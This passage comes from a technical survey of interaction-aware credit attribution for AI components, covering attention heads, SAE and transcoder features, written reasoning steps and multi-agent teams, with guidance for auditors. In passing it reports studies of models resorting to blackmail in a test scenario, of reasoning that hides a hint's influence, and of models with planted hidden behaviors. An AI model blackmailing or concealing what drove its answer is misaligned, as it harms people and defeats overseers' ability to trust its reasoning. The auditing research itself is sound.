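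Pair terms raised the rank correlation in 10 of the 14 subjects. In chemistry, for example, it rose from 0.317 to 0.713. Pair terms lowered the correlation in law from 0.506 to 0.416. In engineering, the additive model already reached 0.873.

This test differs from the earlier ones in several ways, and the experiment does not show which difference matters most. The directions act in different layers, so an early one changes the activations that later ones act on. The test also measures accuracy, whereas the earlier tests mostly used the margin between two answers. Accuracy changes only when an answer becomes right or wrong. If two directions each raise the correct answer's score by half the amount it needs to win, neither changes the accuracy alone, but together they do. Accuracy then shows a strong interaction even though the effects on the score add up.

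The number of directions affected the residual much more here than the number of features did in the earlier tests. In a smaller sample of combinations, the residual was 0.26 with 6 directions and 0.79 with 20.

### Attention heads in Llama

Butler and colleagues also measured accuracy, but with attention heads as players. They applied ProxySPEX, which extracts interactions from trees fitted to sampled ablations, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads each. They studied three groups of three layers (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), so each game had 96 players. The value of a set of heads was the model's accuracy on 120 high-school US history questions when the other heads in the group were set to output zeros. Testing 5,000 random subsets took about two and a half hours on one H100 chip.

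Interactions made up a much larger share of the fitted effects in deeper layers, and interactions between heads in the same layer grew the most. SAE features, by contrast, usually interacted less in later layers. But the two games are very different, since the SAE study removed about eight features at one position in the text, while this one removed about 48 heads at every position and counted correct answers.

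The ablation method also creates some of the interactions within layers. After removing heads, Butler and colleagues scaled up the rest of the layer, so removing half of a layer's heads doubled the output of the others. Each head's contribution therefore depends on how many others remain, even if the heads don't otherwise affect each other. But the same scaling applies in all three groups, so it does not by itself explain why interactions grow with depth.

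The researchers then used the fitted models to choose which heads to keep, and tested the choices on 111 other questions. For every number of heads and every group of layers they tried, the heads chosen with ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than those chosen with an additive model. They also beat the best of 5,000 random choices. The lead over the additive model makes sense if some heads are redundant, since an additive model scores each head separately and may keep two that do the same job. With only 111 test questions, each is worth 0.9 percentage points, so a narrow lead could depend on a few answers.

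### Choosing transcoder features

In April 2026, Chen, He and Mesgarani addressed a similar problem with the features of cross-layer transcoders in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*. A single prompt activates 4,000 to 5,000 features in the models they studied, and having another language model describe and check each feature costs about two cents. They therefore wanted to find a small set of features that reproduces the model's behavior before interpreting any of them.

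Their basic method estimates each feature's effect from slopes. An interaction-aware version reconsiders the features near the cutoff. It pairs each of them with eight features that are safely above the cutoff and calculates

$$\mathrm{Syn}(b,c) = M(bc) - M(b) - M(c)$$

where $M$ is the amount of the behavior that the features recover. This is the pair's Harsanyi dividend. If the median over the eight partners is positive, the borderline feature moves up the ranking.

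The table shows how far the next-token probabilities were from the original model's on the IOI task, measured by KL divergence. A perfect match would be 0.

| Features kept | Llama-3.2-1B, slopes only | Llama-3.2-1B, with interactions | Gemma-2-2B, slopes only | Gemma-2-2B, with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.33 | 1.22 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 1.12 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 200 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

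The interaction-aware method did about as well with 50 features as the basic method did with 75. Its advantage was nearly gone at 100 features and had disappeared by 200, because a larger set includes most of the borderline features anyway.

A third method, which tests features one at a time, scored 0.81 on Gemma with 50 features, so a method could improve on slopes without measuring interactions. But its score rose very little as the sets grew. Only about 185 features per prompt in Gemma and 255 in Llama had any effect when tested alone, so the method had to rank the rest at random. Chen and colleagues attribute this to redundancy and compensation, which also cause backup heads in GPT-2 to go undetected.

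One of the rescued features responds to words that begin with J. It had a positive interaction of 0.156 with a feature for given names, so the two recovered more together than separately. It also had an interaction of −0.375 with a feature for "Jacob", which probably carries much of the same information. By design, the method ignores negative medians, so it never moves a feature down for being redundant. Duplicates could therefore waste some of the only 50 places available.

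### Three features at a time in a biology model

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, went beyond pairs. The model, Geneformer, is a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million single cells. In March 2026, Kendiukhov reported removing eight trios of SAE features, each with one feature from layers 0, 5 and 11. Seven of the trios combined features for the same kind of biological process. The outcome was the change in features at layer 17, and the main measure was

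$$R_{ABC} = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|}$$

where each $d$ is the effect of removing the features named. The ratio averaged 0.74 for pairs in earlier work and 0.59 for trios from the same process. Out of 5,000 measured effects of removing a trio, 94% were smaller than the sum of the separate effects and only 7 were larger.

Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy deepens with the order of the interaction, and that the model has no logic gates that require several of these features at once. The separate effects clearly overlap, but the low ratios of joint effect to summed separate effects fit AND gates better than OR gates. In an AND game among three features, removing any one does all the damage, so the ratio would be 1/3. In an OR game, the features can replace one another and only removing all three has an effect, so the ratio would be far above 1.

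They could also come from a chain, in which the feature at layer 0 acts partly through the one at layer 5. Removing both then has little more effect than removing the first. Effects with opposite signs also lower the ratio. For example, +3 and −1 add up to 2, which gives a ratio of 1/2 without any interaction.

The drop from 0.74 to 0.59 is also less striking than it looks, because the ratio can fall simply as the denominator grows. For a target that needs every feature, it falls from 1/2 for pairs to 1/3 for trios. If the separate effects are equal and we set each to 1, the averages imply that the second removal adds 0.48 and the third adds 0.29. Each removal adds less than the one before, but we can't tell from this whether the features are interchangeable.

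### Dividends without ablation

All of these studies change the model and measure the effect. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, May 2026) calculates Harsanyi dividends for attention heads without removing any. For 500 math word problems, it records which tokens each head attends to most. The value of a group of heads is the joint entropy of their records, which measures how much the records vary from problem to problem.

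Nearly every pair of heads in the first layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, scored 6.215, which Bouchaffra interprets as high redundancy. But 6.215 is also the natural logarithm of 500, the number of problems. A head's record for a whole problem is a long list of positions, so two problems almost never produce the same list. Each head then has 500 different records, and its entropy is $\ln 500$, the highest value that 500 samples allow. The combined records of two heads are also all different and have the same entropy. The pair's score is therefore

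$$\ln 500 + \ln 500 - \ln 500 = \ln 500 \approx 6.215$$

Two columns of 500 different random numbers would get the same score, and with 1,000 problems the score would be 6.908. A few pairs scored 6.204, as expected if one head gave identical records for four pairs of problems.

The signs are also inconsistent. If every nonempty group of heads has the value $\ln 500$, the game is an OR game, and the paper's general formula gives dividends of −6.215 for pairs and +6.215 for trios. Bouchaffra reports positive pairs and negative trios. An appendix reverses the sign by using negative entropy as the value, but this should also make the dividends of single heads negative, and the paper keeps them positive.

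Bouchaffra presents the trios with negative scores as evidence of higher-order redundancy. The example from GPT-2 is a score of −5.403 for heads 0, 1 and 2. The reversed formula gives this value if heads 0 and 2 have a different record for every problem and head 1 has an entropy of 5.403. Head 1 does have a lower entropy than the others, and the lowest pair scores in that layer are about 5.4, so the trio's score is probably head 1's entropy with a minus sign.

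More problems or shorter records could improve the estimate of how much the heads' attention patterns have in common, but the estimate would not measure redundancy in behavior. Two heads can attend to the same token and copy different information from it, or attend to different tokens and have the same effect on the output. This game does not include the model's output, so the dividends can't show whether one head could replace another.

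The paper includes one ablation experiment, which scores each head in GPT-2 by adding its entropy to half of its pair scores, then removes the lowest-scoring heads. Removing 20% of the heads this way raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38 for random removal. Random removal sometimes did better when 12% or less of the heads were removed. These results suggest that heads whose attention varies little are safer to remove, at least in large numbers. They don't support the redundancy interpretation, because sharing more information with other heads raises a head's score and makes the method more likely to keep it.

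## What an overseer can conclude from credit scores

An auditor or developer usually calculates credit scores to make a decision, such as whether to declare a component irrelevant, how to disable a behavior, or how to assign responsibility for a failure. These decisions need different quantities, as we can see in the backup game, where $a$ and $b$ can replace each other and $c$ is always needed.

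| Decision | Quantity needed | Its value in the backup game | What leave-one-out effects suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare $a$ irrelevant | Effect of adding $a$ to every coalition | 1 if only $c$ is on, otherwise 0 | $a$ has no effect |
| Disable the behavior by removing $a$ and $b$ | Loss from removing both together | 1 | A loss of 0 |
| Assign responsibility | A rule for dividing the total | 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 under the Shapley value | All of it belongs to $c$ |

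### Three decisions

A component is irrelevant if adding it never changes the value of any coalition. A component with a leave-one-out effect of 0 may still be relevant as a backup for another component, and one with a Shapley value of 0 may still be relevant if its positive and negative effects on different coalitions cancel.

Testing more inputs helps only if they include ones that reveal a feature's effect. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that a feature isn't necessarily safe to drop even if its Shapley values are 0 on all the data. Suppose a model has two features that always match in the data, and missing features are filled in with values from the data. The model outputs 0 on (0, 0), 1 on (1, 1), 0 on (0, 1) and −1 on (1, 0). The first feature then has a Shapley value of 0 on both (0, 0) and (1,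 1). But raising it from 0 to 1 increases the output by 1 if the second feature is 1, and lowers it by 1 if the second feature is 0.

The problem shows up at the mismatched input (1, 0), where the first feature's Shapley value is −½. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's Shapley value is 0 on every combination of values that the features take separately, the model ignores that feature on all those combinations. Shuffling each column of the dataset independently produces such combinations. Attention heads have no columns to shuffle, and nobody can test all $2^{143}$ coalitions of the other heads in GPT-2 small. An auditor can therefore report only that a head had no effect above a certain size in the coalitions and prompts tested.

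An overseer who wants to disable a behavior needs to know the loss from removing the whole planned set of components at once. For the 11 name-movers and backups in GPT-2 small, the separate losses add up to only about half of the joint loss. Shapley values can also understate the joint loss: in the backup game, $a$ and $b$ have a combined Shapley value of 1/3, but removing both destroys the behavior. Measuring the joint loss takes only one extra run per prompt. Scores can help choose which components to remove, and the ablation then tests the choice.

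Dividing responsibility for a joint effect requires a rule, and choosing that rule is partly a normative decision. Suppose $b$ was idle when the failure happened. An auditor who asks which components produced this failure might divide responsibility equally between $a$ and $c$. Another who asks which components make the system prone to such failures would include $b$ and might prefer the Shapley values. More ablations wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both auditors agree on what every ablation does.

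*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) presents a benchmark for AI agents in which different questions about the same action can have different correct answers. An auditor might ask what policy the action followed, where one of its parameters came from or how an error spread.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Auditors may also want to use scores to predict how a model would respond to a small change in its input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such predictions can fail to beat guessing. Their main theorem covers every method that is *complete* (another word for efficient) and *linear*. Linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients,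 which adds up the output's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

Suppose a user wants to know whether slightly raising a feature will raise or lower the output, and has only the scores to go on. Let $p$ be the worst-case probability of a correct answer among models where the output rises, and $q$ the same probability among models where it falls. The theorem says that

$$p + q \leq 1$$

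Flipping a coin also gives $p + q = 1$.

Two models can give a feature the same credit score even though a small change in that feature moves their outputs in opposite directions. Suppose there is one feature, with baseline 0 and current value 1, so completeness forces its score to be $f(1) - f(0)$. One model is $f(x) = x$. The other rises in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.5 at $x = ½$, then falls to 1 at $x = 1$ and keeps falling. The score is 1 for both, but raising $x$ slightly above 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Their Harsanyi dividends and interaction indices are also identical, because the two models have the same value for every coalition.

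The theorem assumes that the models can bend in this way, as neural networks generally can, and that the baseline includes values outside the neighborhood of interest. The scores still validly divide the total, but they don't answer the user's question.

Since the theorem concerns the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods based on the model's behavior near the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

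Restricting the models can restore the guarantee. If the model is linear, for example, the scores reveal the effect of any change. Another solution is to test the change directly. Suppose the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit of the feature, and we want to detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. Bilodeau and colleagues show that testing $n$ random values in that range never raises a false alarm and detects the change with a probability of

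$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives 92% for five runs. When ten features vary together, exceeding 90% takes about 20,000 runs. The guarantee comes from the direct tests, since SHAP and Integrated Gradients do not provide it even when $L$ is known.

### Later results

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) extends the negative results. It defines an informative explanation as one that lets us rule out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the original prediction alone doesn't rule out. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. This is true even for sums of one-feature trees, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly.

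SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs on inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained input. The predictions of a deep enough tree on any finite list of other inputs can therefore change without changing the SHAP values, even if we explain many inputs. If we know a limit on the tree's depth, however, the tree may have too few leaves for this, and SHAP becomes informative.

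This standard is strict because it counts only what we can rule out with certainty, even though a trained model is unlikely to be an arbitrary deep tree. But an explanation can meet the standard without being very useful. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for functions that are constant on each cell of a fixed grid, which resemble ablation games with players that are either on or off. In such a game, the $n$ Shapley values give only $n$ equations in $2^n$ coalition values.

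Retraining causes a different problem when features are strongly correlated, because it can change which of them the model relies on. One version of a credit model might rely mostly on income and a retrained version on the ratio of debt to income. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of such features can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and also put every feature in order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging scores over at least 25 retrained models reduced ranking reversals to below 1%, but features that can replace each other then tie. This instability matters for conclusions about the data or the training method, but an audit of one deployed model doesn't need its scores to hold for other models.

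### Credit for steps in written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an auditor can treat the written steps as players. Suppose a model takes a majority vote among three earlier numbers that agree. As in the OR game, every leave-one-out effect is 0, while each Shapley value is 1/3. The first researchers to try Shapley values on written reasoning blanked out numbers in worked arithmetic, using GPT-4 and older models. But a model rarely encounters such blanks in normal use, and reasoning steps can't be added in arbitrary order, because each depends on the ones before it.

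In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) later let a 14-billion-parameter model write replacements for the sentences in 20 of its solutions to 10 math problems. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, then compared the final answers, excluding replacements with a similar meaning. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than calculations. When the researchers interrupted the model and made it answer immediately, calculations seemed to matter most. A calculation may be necessary for the answer but follow almost automatically from an earlier plan, so its importance depends on whether the model can write it again.

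In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that an idea removed from a model's text often returns later in different words, much as a backup head takes over when another is removed. They therefore resampled until the idea stayed out of the whole text. They tested four models in a scenario where the models had resorted to blackmail. Before they controlled for returning ideas, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important. Afterward, sentences about planning had a larger effect, while sentences about self-preservation had almost none, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. An auditor who read the text and blamed the blackmail on a desire for self-preservation would probably have been wrong.

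Handwritten replacement sentences meant to discourage blackmail usually had little effect, but replacements with a similar purpose that the model itself generated reduced blackmail by up to 100%.

These methods measure a step's effect without dividing credit among steps. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) scores how much each step depends on each earlier one, but its equations are linear, so they can't represent joint effects.

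Shah (2026) applies Shapley values to the steps of AI agents in *Causal Agent Replay*. The value of a coalition is the probability of failure when its steps keep their original actions and the agent chooses the others again. In one simulation, a failure occurs only if two steps both go wrong. The reported total effect of 0.91 implies that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when chosen again. The failure rate is therefore 1 with both original steps, 0.3 with one and 0.09 with neither. Each step's Shapley value is

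$$\tfrac12\big[(0.3 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.3)\big] = 0.455$$

and the estimates were 0.44 and 0.45. An irrelevant third step scored about 0. Replacing only one of the two faulty steps lowers the failure rate by 0.7, so the two separate effects would add up to 1.4. This shows that the estimator works on a known fault in a simulation, but Shah did not test it on known faults in real agents.

### Credit for agents from a single run

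Rerunning a team of agents for every coalition is expensive, and removing one agent can change what the others write. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) avoid reruns in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Their *semantic Shapley value* comes from the record of one run:

1. List the items on a scoring rubric that the final output satisfies, with their weights.
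2. Have a language model trace each item back to the earlier statements that support it and note which agent made each connection.
3. Find the sets of agents whose work is enough to support the item, and drop any set that contains a smaller sufficient set.
4. Give a coalition the item's weight if it contains one of the remaining sets. Calculate the Harsanyi dividends and divide each one equally among its members.

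In one example, agent B finds a piece of evidence, C rewrites it, and E uses it in the answer. The trace suggests two sufficient sets, {B, E} and {B, C, E}. The larger set contains the smaller one, so the method drops it. B and E then get half the credit each, and C gets none. (The formal definition leaves out connections for statements that agents introduce themselves, which would leave B without credit, but the worked example includes them.)

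The division satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the dummy axiom and additivity, so the graph of connections determines a unique set of scores. More than one graph is possible, though, because the graph depends on a language model's judgments about which statements mean the same thing and which support others. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that there is one correct graph.

They first compared the method with exact Shapley values on 50 medical questions answered by teams of three agents.

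| Method | Rank correlation with exact Shapley values | Average calls to a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1 | 95.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.575 | 54.8 |
| A language model judging the whole record | 0.479 | 13.7 |
| Semantic Shapley value | 0.814 | 13.7 |

The result is good considering that it took one-seventh of the calls, but the test is less simple than it sounds. Jiang and colleagues say they designed the task to have no interaction effects, but without interactions or noise, leave-one-out effects would equal the Shapley values. The task apparently did include redundancy, because one recurring error was to miss cases where either of two agents could satisfy a rubric item.

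In a second test, they inserted false statements into agents' work in four kinds of team and compared the resulting drop in performance with each agent's credit score. The average rank correlation was 0.868 for medium and strong errors, 0.612 for weak errors and 0.810 for removing an agent. Several of the individual correlations were 0.9, 0.7 or 0.5, which would fit rankings of only five agents. The scores seem useful for finding influential agents, but a few changes in rank could alter these results considerably.

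Credit scores computed without counterfactual runs don't show what the team would have done under other conditions. An idle agent that would have taken over after a failure gets no credit, just as an inactive backup head gets none. Jiang and colleagues also found agents that contributed little content but controlled enough of the process that corrupting them made the team fail. An auditor who disabled only the highest-scoring agents could miss both kinds.

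The record may also omit something that affected the output. Macar and colleagues selected 40 questions for which a hint made a model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the suggested wrong answer. For each question, they found written reasoning that led to that answer without mentioning the hint. A method that traces only the written statements would probably give the hint no credit.

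### Whether scores help people find faults

No published study appears to have tested whether interaction scores help people or automated auditors find a planted or known fault. The closest evidence concerns other kinds of score. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value in 3,735 interactions between people and AI. The explanations consistently made analysts more confident but did not improve their performance.

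*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) labels each feature by how it interacts with the others, but does not test the labels on users. When two features were nearly identical, models relied mainly on one, and the method labeled the other inactive instead of redundant. An auditor might wrongly take "inactive" to mean that the model could never use the feature. Kang and colleagues, whose SPEX method searches for large interactions, warn that reading interactions by hand can be slow.

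*AuditBench* (2026) tests other tools by giving them to an AI agent that investigates models with planted hidden behaviors and makes ten guesses about each model. Tools that use a model's internal activations helped with some models, but did worse than the best tools that use only its outputs. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that success with planted behaviors may not carry over to ones that arise naturally.

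A similar experiment could test interaction scores directly. Researchers could train models with planted backup mechanisms, give some auditors scores only for single paths and others scores for pairs of paths as well, and compare how often each group disables the behavior.

### What a report of scores should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attribution scores, which includes the exact output, the baseline, the number of samples, the random seeds and the method's known weaknesses. The checklist is for single-feature scores, so it doesn't include the largest group that receives its own score. The table lists what a report of interaction scores needs, using the experiment on all 1,024 subsets of ten heads in GPT-2 small as an example.

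| Item | What to state | Ten-head experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Players | What can be removed and what always stays on | Ten heads; all other heads stay on |
| Baseline | What replaces a removed part | Average outputs from 30 altered sentences |
| Behavior measure | The quantity $v(S)$ and the prompts | Margin between two names, averaged over 30 prompts |
| Index | The scoring rule and whether the scores add up to the total | Largest positive and negative joint effects, which need not add up to it |
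| Maximum order | The largest group with its own score | Two |
| Number of runs | How many coalitions, and how they were chosen | All 1,024, for each of five samples of prompts |
| Held-out error | Error on coalitions not used to calculate the scores | Does not apply, because no coalition is left out |

When scores are estimated from sampled coalitions, the held-out coalitions should resemble the change the overseer plans to make. A surrogate that predicts random coalitions well can still miss two components that back each other up. If the overseer plans to remove three heads from an otherwise intact model, the report should give both the average and the largest error for removals of about that size.
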